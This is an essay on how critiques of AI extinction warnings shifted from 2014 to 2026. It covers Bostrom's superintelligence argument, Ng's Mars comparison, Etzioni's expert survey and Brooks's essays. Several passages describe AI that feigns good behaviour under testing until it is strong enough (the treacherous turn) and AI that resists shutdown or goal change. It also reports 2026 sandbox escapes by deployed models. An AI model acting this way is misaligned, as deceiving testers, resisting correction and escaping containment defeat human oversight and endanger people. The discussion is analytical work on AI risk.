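# From "superintelligence is too far off" to "AI doom is hype": how criticism of AI extinction warnings changed, 2014–2026

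## Superintelligence, extinction warnings and two kinds of objection

An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Such warnings became regular news in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, and several famous scientists and businessmen voiced similar fears.

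Critics responded at once. Between 2014 and 2018, prominent AI researchers mostly argued that the kind of machines Bostrom described were decades or centuries away. From 2023, many critics argued instead that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do and that the companies building it benefit from the exaggeration. These objections could be rival views or two parts of one view, depending on the exact claims in each and in the original warnings.

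### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and the ability to deal with other people as well as original scientific work. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, kept nearly the same definition and pointed out that it also excludes a chess program, however well it plays, because the program is smart only at chess. Both works left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

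Bostrom's case for danger starts with the claim that humans dominate other animals because of a modest advantage in general intelligence. The fate of gorillas, for example, now depends more on people than on gorillas. A machine with a comparable advantage over people could put humanity in the gorillas' position. He also expected the advantage to grow quickly. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid its designers could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good had called this loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The first system to go through it might gain such a lead that nobody could effectively oppose it.

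That much power would do no harm if the machine's goals matched ours, but Bostrom saw no reason to assume they would. Bostrom (2012) had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* for his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care about human welfare or only about calculating the digits of pi, and Bostrom thought the second kind would be much easier to build.

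A system with a pointless goal can still be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and computing power, and harder to reach if the system is switched off. Systems with very different final goals therefore have reason to pursue the same few intermediate ones, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. His best-known example, repeated for a general audience in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), is a superintelligent system whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Even without hating people, such a system would have reason to eliminate them, because they might switch it off and leave the world with fewer paperclips. It could also use the atoms in their bodies.

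This is worse than an ordinary engineering problem because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. People usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and then repairing it. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to stop them from replacing it or changing its goal, and by hypothesis it would be able to. Bostrom remarks that a failure of this sort can therefore happen at most once. Testing the system beforehand would not show that it was safe, because an intelligent enough system with an unfriendly goal would do best by behaving well in the laboratory until it was too strong to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

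Every part of this argument is open to doubt. Bostrom himself wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and he concluded only that existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) was a plausible default outcome. In a review quoted in the online discussion post *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. This is a serious objection, and it doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence might arrive.

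### An argument without a date

The reasoning so far does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom says in his preface that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is close. Gregor Betz (2017) maps the book's central argument step by step in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, and his version of the main thesis gives no date. The thesis is only that an explosion of machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of it.

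Bostrom was more cautious about dates than many of the experts he cited. He reported surveys that asked when there would be human-level machine intelligence, meaning a system able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers across all groups were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom thought these figures gave too little weight to later dates, and that even a 10% chance of such a system not arriving by 2100 was too low. Respondents were also asked how long it would take to get from human level to superintelligence. Combined, they gave a 10% chance that it would take two years or less and a 75% chance that it would take thirty years or less. Bostrom thought a fast transition was more likely than they did.

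He hadn't always been so reserved. His 1998 paper set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. Critics who thought he expected it soon therefore had some basis, though they were relying on a position he had since softened.

In January 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that researches how to make advanced AI safe, published one argument for working now on a danger that may be a century away. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* uses a hypothetical example in which artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability across the board, is 200 years off, but a safe version would take 250. The long wait would then be little comfort. Safety work tends to lag behind capability, so it needs a head start, and nobody knows how much time is left for one because nobody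 knows when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

This seems right, but distance still affects how urgent the problem is. If everyone knew that superintelligence was five hundred years away, Bostrom's reasoning would be just as sound, but the case for spending money on the problem this decade would be weak. To refute the argument itself, a critic has to show that superintelligence is impossible or that one of the steps from superintelligence to catastrophe fails.

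### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Most people came across these ideas through a few celebrities' remarks. An early example was a newspaper article that the physicist Stephen Hawking published in May 2014 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. According to the summary at the top of The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

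On 3 August, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). On 24 October, in reply to an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) included both qualifications in its text but omitted them from its headline.

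The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, from December 2014, quotes Hawking's reply to a question about the software that helped him speak: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He expected such a machine to redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered questions on Reddit and wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". In his full answer, given in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, he wrote that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that the worry would come a few decades later.

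These remarks drew attention but contained very little argument. Russell was the only AI researcher among the people named. MIRI complained that readers remembered that Hawking finds AI scary, but not the reasoning behind the fear. Much of the early criticism was therefore aimed at a slogan, and it is hard to blame the critics entirely for that.

The first replies to Hawking came within days, when Ingham and Mollard (2014) asked several academics about his warning for the AFP news agency article *Artificial intelligence*. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, was pleased that someone from the hard sciences had spoken out. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and moral philosopher in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said that Hawking had no data to support it. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought full AI was "still a long way off", probably many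 decades away and certainly not in his lifetime. Bostrom told AFP that the threat was not immediate, but that machine intelligence would eventually overtake biological intelligence, with significant existential risks.

### What "implausible" covered

Those replies differed too much to be summed up as experts finding superintelligence implausible. Cohn said "many decades", which falls comfortably inside the range that Bostrom himself thought likely, so the two men hardly disagreed on the forecast. Ganascia complained of a lack of data on whether machines will develop independently of people, but that also means there is no data showing that they won't. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that full AI would come in the next few decades. He differed from Hawking only over the likely result, and he still allowed that AI might "conceivably" destroy people.

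One early critic, the philosopher John Searle, came close to calling the danger impossible. In a review of Bostrom's book, he argued that computers have no consciousness, so they have no real motives and cannot set out to destroy anybody. MIRI replied that even if Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not "really" play chess, a person whose life depended on the result would still care a great deal about its moves. The reply also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code, without any malice. Searle may well be right about consciousness, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on machines being conscious.

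The distance objection, defined broadly, is the claim that superintelligence is impossible, or so remote that working on its dangers now is pointless. The "remote" version combines a forecast with a judgement about what follows from it, but people often offered one without the other. Cohn gave AFP a forecast. The computer scientist Andrew Ng offered both in 2015, when he compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. The next year, Oren Etzioni surveyed AI experts about when superintelligence might arrive.

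### Objections about priorities, speech and motive

The objection that superintelligence is too far off is a claim about the world, as is Davis's doubt about intelligence and power. Much of the later criticism is instead about the warnings themselves and the people who give them.

The distraction objection is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. For example, a critic might say that legislators should deal with wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition software before they hold hearings on superintelligence. This is a claim about priorities, and the critic can make it without taking a view on whether superintelligence is possible. The relevant evidence is whether concern about one problem crowds out concern about the other.

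Critics who call extinction warnings hype object to their effect, arguing that they make AI seem more capable than it is and so benefit those who build it. If the head of an AI company tells a parliament that the firm's next model could end civilisation, investors may conclude that the firm will soon own the most powerful technology in history, while a critic will say that the model is not that powerful. The objection therefore depends on AI being less capable than the warnings suggest. Critics can also exaggerate what AI can do, and the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for this in 2021. The hype objection became common after May 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

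Some critics go further and accuse large AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, by stoking fear to win rules that burden smaller rivals or open-source ones, which publish their models for anyone to use. If a law required a licence costing ten million dollars a year to train a large model, for example, a university group that gives its models away would have to stop training them. The fee would be easily affordable for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

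The charge that AI doom is hype is a claim about motive, and it could be true of a company whose warnings were also true. Proof of such a motive would justify giving the company's word less weight and examining any other evidence more closely. The charge had little basis in 2014, because Bostrom and Hawking held university posts and OpenAI, later one of its chief targets, did not exist until December 2015.

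## Andrew Ng's Mars comparison and Oren Etzioni's expert survey, 2015–2016

Andrew Ng made the best-known version of the objection that superintelligence is too far off. He had taught AI at Stanford and founded the Google Brain research project before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In early 2015 a reporter for the website Fusion asked him about the fears of people like Musk and Hawking. In the interview, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng replied that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in a few hundred years people may have settled Mars and pollution may be killing them, which would be a pressing problem then, but that nobody can work on it productively now.

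Ng used the comparison at least twice more in early 2016, each time about a slightly different danger. *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, an answer he wrote for the question-and-answer site Quora, applied it to "evil superintelligence" and added that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he applied it to "killer robots" on 9 March at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco. A drone that picks its own targets needs nothing like Bostrom's superintelligence, and an army could build one long before anyone settles Mars. Ng meant robots clever enough to turn on people, but a listener could easily have thought he was dismissing autonomous weapons as well.

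### Ng's reasons

Ng wrote on Quora that almost all the value of deep learning at the time came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Given enough emails marked as spam or not spam, for instance, it learns to sort new ones. The supply of labelled data limits how far this method can go, and Ng saw no realistic path from supervised learning to a threat to humanity.

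Ng told Fusion that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. People must therefore learn in some other way, which nobody yet knew how to copy.

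Ng therefore thought safety work was premature. A dangerous machine would depend on ideas nobody had come up with yet, and researchers can't do much to make a machine safe if they don't know how it will work. The danger might become real in hundreds or thousands of years. Until then, Ng thought, people should worry about the problems AI would cause much sooner, above all job losses.

Ng's time estimate is the weakest part of his argument. He said "I don't know" even as he offered hundreds or thousands of years, and he wrote on Quora that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough but nobody could predict when one would come. If so, nobody could know that it was centuries away. The translation example doesn't help much either, because a machine that learns less efficiently than a person can make up for it with more data. This is roughly how the language models of the 2020s came to translate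 well, by learning from far more text than any person could read. Ng's argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that early work is useless, which could be true even if the danger were quite close.

Ng was also inconsistent about how people should respond to the warnings. At the conference he said he didn't object to other people forming committees to study the danger, though he didn't want to sit on one. On Quora he wrote that fears of killer AI were already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He was making the distraction objection seven years before it became common, but he gave no example of a misdirected policy or budget.

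### Russell's reply to the comparison

Stuart Russell, who had signed Hawking's newspaper article in 2014, answered the Mars remark in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't say in advance how much time they needed.

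Russell also thought the comparison was false. It sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He instead compared this work to a plan to send everybody to Mars without first asking what they would eat, drink or breathe there.

Russell's asteroid comparison answers the claim that distance alone makes a problem unimportant, but it is weaker against Ng's claim that early work would be useless. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and physicists know roughly what would deflect it. Nobody in 2015 had comparable knowledge of superintelligent machines. Russell gives a better reply in the rest of his article, where he attributes the danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective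 whether or not they specified it correctly. Engineers already built systems this way. Russell's example is social-media software that learned to get more clicks by manipulating what its users liked. If he is right about the source of the danger, researchers had something to work on in 2015 without waiting for the ideas Ng said were missing. Ng could still fairly doubt how much of that work would apply to very different machines.

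### Jobs, and Ng's employer

Ng wanted people to worry about AI replacing jobs, which he told the conference audience would happen "in the next couple of years". He suggested a basic income, a living wage that the government pays to everyone. But he doubted that the United States was ready for one and thought that paying people to study might work better.

Ng's warning about jobs was probably early too. AI may have replaced some jobs by 2018, but American unemployment fell over those years. Ten years later there is much more evidence for the worry. Etzioni (2026), in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, agrees with Gates that AI is displacing workers, starting with the young. But job losses took longer to appear than Ng expected, and the danger he put centuries away came to look much closer, so his sense of which problems were near was not very reliable.

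Ng's job is relevant because from 2023 he and others would accuse people who warn of extinction of serving commercial interests. In 2016 he was a senior employee of a company that, as he told the same conference, earned huge amounts from better search and better-placed advertisements, both of which relied on deep learning. Such a company clearly benefits if the public does not fear AI. There is no sign that this shaped his opinion, and someone protecting his employer's product would be unlikely to volunteer that it was about to put people out of work. Still, anyone who distrusts warnings from people employed by AI companies should be equally wary of their reassurances.

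### Etzioni on intelligence and autonomy

Oren Etzioni, a computer science professor who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued in an essay that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", an objection that did not depend on how soon superintelligence might arrive. The University of Washington's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reprints the essay's main lines, including his comparison of the claim that AI will start doing what it wants to the claim that a calculator will start making its own calculations. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a collection of similar opinions from May 2015, quotes him at more length. Etzioni thought that intelligence and free will were entirely different things, and that people were wrong to assume a smart computer would create its own goals and have its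 own will.

Etzioni's clearest example, in an October 2017 lecture, was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before. He said that AlphaGo didn't know it had won, and called it a fancy calculator applied to the possible moves in a game. People confuse intelligence with autonomy, he said, because they are used to human intelligence, which comes with autonomy.

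Bostrom would accept much of this, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But his argument never required the machine to invent a goal, and in his paperclip example people give it one.

In a stronger version of Etzioni's argument, engineers choose whether to build autonomy into a machine. A calculator does nothing until someone presses its keys, and AlphaGo only picks moves. The Marginal Revolution post added a commercial reason to expect more machines like these: nobody would buy a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might ask for a raise.

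That seems right about opinions. But customers do want machines that can do long tasks without supervision, the kind of autonomy that matters for Bostrom's argument, and companies have been building them. In 2014 Etzioni could point out that no program could pass a science test for nine-year-olds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect full automation of AI research in late 2027, based on the trend in a graph Anthropic published of how far it has automated its own research and development tasks.

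He also made a moderate version of the argument that superintelligence was too far off, telling Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over fifty or a hundred years but not an urgent matter. In a talk in Seattle in November 2016, which GeekWire covered, he said that the idea of evil AI was distracting people from job losses and AI-guided weapons.

### The survey of March 2016

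Etzioni suspected that Bostrom's figures for when human-level AI would arrive came from the wrong experts, so he surveyed others. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. The AAAI names fellows for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The survey, detailed in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and ended, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

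Eighty fellows (41%) replied. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). The numbers of people in the table were calculated from the percentages, and the calendar dates from the month of the survey.

| Answer | Share | People | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | to March 2026 |
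| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | March 2026 to March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | after March 2041 |
| Never | 25% | 20 | – |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He could point to the 92.5% who had answered "more than 25 years" or "never", but 75% of respondents expected superintelligence to arrive at some point. A writer could have used the same results to support an alarming article or a reassuring one.

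We can also learn very little from the answer that most respondents chose. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 3000 would have ticked the same box. A fellow who thought there was a 30% chance of it before 2041 would probably have ticked it too, since respondents couldn't give probabilities. We also don't know what the 113 fellows who didn't reply would have said.

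"Never" is the most surprising answer. Russell wrote in 2019 that he had only recently seen serious AI researchers claim in public that superhuman AI was impossible, and he compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure. But the twenty fellows who answered "never" may not all have meant that it was impossible, since some could have expected governments to ban such machines or civilisation to collapse first.

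### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Russell was one of the eighty respondents. He had answered "more than 25 years", and he was annoyed that his reply was counted as evidence that he saw no threat. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, wrote a response for the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. It objects that Etzioni drew a conclusion about danger from a survey that contained no question about danger, an objection that seems to me unanswerable.

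Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell say that Etzioni treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and assumed that anyone who expected superintelligence to take longer could not be worried about it. By the same logic, they add, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Dafoe and Russell also argue that Etzioni's results agree with Bostrom's. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%, so most of them would have chosen the same answer as Russell in Etzioni's survey. Bostrom might have chosen it too, because he thought his respondents' dates were too early. Dafoe and Russell joke that Etzioni could as easily have written "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That would also have overstated the results, because respondents could expect superintelligence without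 thinking it inevitable.

Their historical example is less convincing. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but experts have also promised things that never came. Russell himself wrote in *Scientific American* that there were probably decades to plan for superintelligence.

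Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, appears below their article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended the survey only by saying that scientists should judge the risk from data and that his article had offered some, without explaining how a question about dates could measure opinion about danger. He wrote "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements.

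### Bostrom's survey and its respondents

Etzioni's suspicion about Bostrom's sample was reasonable, though. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the 2012–2013 survey behind the dates in Bostrom's book. Müller and Bostrom asked when human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, which was a better design than Etzioni's because it let respondents express doubt. They also asked how good or bad the result would be, and the answers implied about a one-in-three chance that it would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

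But 72 of their 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and people who choose to work on that are likely to think it achievable fairly soon. Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, points out that this group had the highest response rate (64%, against 31% overall) and typically gave earlier dates than the rest. Only 29 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. Dafoe and Russell rely on those 29 when they write that more than half of the top researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome, so "more than half" could be as few as fifteen people.

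In early 2017 Walsh put the same question about dates to authors from two large AI conferences, to robotics experts and to readers of a news website. The table gives the median answers.

| Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Walsh, AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
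| Walsh, non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Mainstream AI researchers expected human-level AI about twenty years later than Bostrom's respondents did. The dates by which Bostrom's respondents saw a 10% and a 50% chance of it were closer to those given by the newspaper-reading public. Etzioni was right that a different sample would give later dates. However, Walsh thought it very difficult to conclude much from Etzioni's own survey because the question was ambiguous and the answer choices were so coarse.

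### The answers against the forecasts of late 2026

None of the eighty fellows expected superintelligence by March 2026, and it had not arrived by then. Only six chose the next period, which runs until 2041.

Many forecasters now expect superintelligence in that period, some of them near its start. On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. That is close to Bostrom's superintelligence, though his definition requires a machine to be *much* smarter than the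 best people.

Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%.

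A forecast that moves this much in three months could move again. The same group published a scenario in April 2025 in which superintelligence arrived in 2027. By the end of 2025, its model's estimate was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group says it wrote the November update in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, but doubts that any would change the main conclusions. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people expect full superintelligence that year, when it is only a possibility.

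The 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years" could still be right, and this may not be certain until 2041. But 2027 and 2034 both fall in the period that 7.5% of respondents chose. Etzioni's inference now looks weaker than the fellows' answers. He treated anything more than 25 years off as too distant to count as a threat, yet barely ten years later well-informed people are arguing about whether superintelligence will arrive next year. If the shorter forecasts are even roughly right, most of the time available to prepare fell in the years when he thought the subject could wait.

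### Etzioni's later views

In a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Etzioni said what would change his mind. He proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was coming, like the birds that warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It also argues that anyone who had put self-driving cars and AI doctors into real use would already have had to solve limited versions of the safety problem. Etzioni's proposal was still an improvement on the survey, because it tied the question of when to worry to things that people could observe.

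Etzioni's public statements in 2026 are mostly about other dangers. In October he debated the physicist Max Tegmark, who had once appeared with him as a fellow optimist on the Seattle radio station KUOW. Etzioni (2026) reports in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark* that they agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. An OpenAI system had escaped that summer from its sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and they disagreed over whether this was a case of rogue AI or human error.

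*The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, by Schlott, quotes Etzioni as saying in the debate, "I worry more about human stupidity than about artificial intelligence." He was also "terrified" that politicians would regulate AI badly out of a fear that "cynical forces" were fanning. This resembles the later complaint that somebody profits from the alarm, but he accused politicians of exploiting the fear and named no company.

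Etzioni does not seem to have published an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI since 2023, or a new date for superintelligence to replace the 25-year horizon from 2016.

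## Rodney Brooks's essays on mistaken AI predictions, 2014–2018

Rodney Brooks, one of the eighty fellows who answered Etzioni's survey, went further than Etzioni or Ng in explaining why people misjudge the future of AI. He also published forecasts with specific dates, so that anyone could check them. According to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he directed MIT's AI laboratory from 1997 to 2007. He co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold robots to factories.

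### Intent and understanding

Brooks replied to the warnings in a November 2014 essay for Rethink Robotics, which Robohub also published as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He accepted that deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on examples, had made progress. A program could now tell whether a photograph showed a cat. But he argued that it didn't know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. It also had no goals and couldn't explain how it had reached its answer.

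Brooks thought a malevolent machine would need an intent to do harm, enough understanding of people to outwit them, and hands or tools better than ours. He used the Roomba to show how far off such a machine was. He thought the Roomba had perhaps more volition than any other robot, since it set off on a schedule and circled over a patch of floor when its sensors detected the sound of dirt. But it treated a person like any other obstacle and had no concept of a house.

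Brooks argued that faster computers would not close the gap by themselves. He gave the example of winged aircraft, which people had been building for over a century before researchers at MIT got one to land on a branch as birds do, mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. He thought that with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within thirty years, but he expected a machine capable of deliberate evil to take "most likely, centuries".

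### The reply on dates and malice

Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They found that experts had done no better than anyone else, and that people tended to guess it was 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

In January 2015, MIRI published a reply quoting Sotala, who found it odd that Brooks said everyone was guessing and then, in the next paragraph, confidently said human-level AI was too far away to worry about. Sotala argued that if nobody knows, people shouldn't be confident in either direction. MIRI added that someone in 1850 had good reason to doubt that aircraft would arrive within sixty years, but no good reason to say they were centuries off. The same objection applies to Ng's estimate.

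MIRI fully accepted the point about aircraft and computing power, but thought it applied to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected steady growth in computing to bring human-level AI by about 2029. Bostrom's argument didn't rely on such a trend.

MIRI also quoted Russell's mathematical argument that a machine can be dangerous without malice. If a machine's objective includes only some of the variables that an outcome depends on, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. For example, a factory control system designed to maximise output might drain a nearby river for a tiny gain in production if its objective left out the river's water level.

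Russell still described the danger this way in February 2026, when he warned in New Delhi that civilisation could become "collateral damage" (Fortune, 2026). That July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped their sandboxes and hacked into other systems. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel called such models "amoral" rather than evil, because they were only trying to complete their goals (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). No one died, but the incidents were examples of harm from a system with a goal and no ill will, a possibility Brooks had left out in 2014.

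### Four scenarios

Brooks returned to the subject in September 2017 with a long blog essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. Brooks (2017) began by praising a newspaper article in which Etzioni had argued that AI was no existential threat. He was equally critical of forecasts of mass unemployment, which Ng took seriously. He criticized a news story suggesting that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years, when by his count no robots were yet doing those jobs.

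He sorted the predictions he objected to into four scenarios:

- **Artificial general intelligence.** Brooks thought it was possible in principle, but much further off than most pundits said. People might not be clever enough to build it.
- **The Singularity.** This is an intelligence explosion with results that nobody can foresee. He compared belief in it to a religion.
- **Misaligned values.** Very capable machines do not share human values, and this causes all sorts of trouble.
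- **Evil machines.** They come to dislike people and decide to destroy them. Brooks considered this a Hollywood fantasy and "even wronger" than the fear of misaligned values.

Bostrom's argument combines the Singularity with misaligned values and doesn't depend on an AI hating humans. In 2014 Brooks had criticized only the idea of an evil machine, so his second essay at least addressed Bostrom's argument.

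One reader worried that people could use similar arguments to dismiss global warming. Brooks replied that there had long been data on global warming, but "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. That claim is stronger than any in the essay, and as Sotala had pointed out, a lack of evidence that something is possible doesn't show that it is impossible.

### Would a capable machine understand the harm?

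Brooks's main objection to the misaligned machine scenario was that nobody would ever build such a machine. He quoted an unnamed writer's version of the paperclip example and argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing for the people who had set its goal.

The standard answer is that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. A con artist has to know what the victim wants, and uses that knowledge to steal. A superintelligent paperclip maker could likewise know that its owners wanted just enough paperclips for the office, but this would change its behaviour only if its goal was to do what they wanted. Bostrom's treacherous turn even requires the machine to understand people, since it has to know what will reassure them.

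MIRI quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker meant this as reassurance that a clever machine need not want to take over the world. But the remark also counts against Brooks, because there is no reason to think intelligence makes a machine kind if it doesn't make it ambitious.

A better version of Brooks's objection is about engineers. If a machine can understand what people mean, its makers can build it to act on that meaning, and customers will insist that they do. Chatbots already do this to some extent. Someone who asks for a short summary doesn't get a single word, and the old comparison with a genie that grants wishes too literally now looks dated. But engineers also need to make the system follow the intended meaning when ignoring it would be an easier way to reach its goal. The sandbox escapes of 2026 suggest that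 they can't yet do this reliably.

In 2014 Brooks thought machines were harmless partly because they did not understand people, and in 2017 he thought a very powerful machine would be harmless because it would understand them. Both claims could be true, but neither essay deals properly with a machine that understands people well and has a goal that conflicts with theirs.

Brooks also thought it was hopeless to try to prove mathematically that a machine's goals match ours, when large teams couldn't even prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He found it reassuring that people have used horses for thousands of years without such proofs, even though horses have desires of their own and are much stronger than people. However, people control horses because people are more intelligent, so the example fits Bostrom's comparison with gorillas rather well.

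### The seven errors

Brooks blamed mistaken predictions about AI on seven errors. One was overestimating a new technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run. His example was GPS, which the US military nearly cancelled several times before it became essential to aircraft and power grids. Brooks thought AI would probably follow the same course, so he expected its eventual effects to be larger than people imagined.

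Another error comes from what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, such as "learn" and "play", that have many meanings. People who hear that a program has learned to play Go imagine that it learned the way a person would. The other five errors relate more directly to superintelligence.

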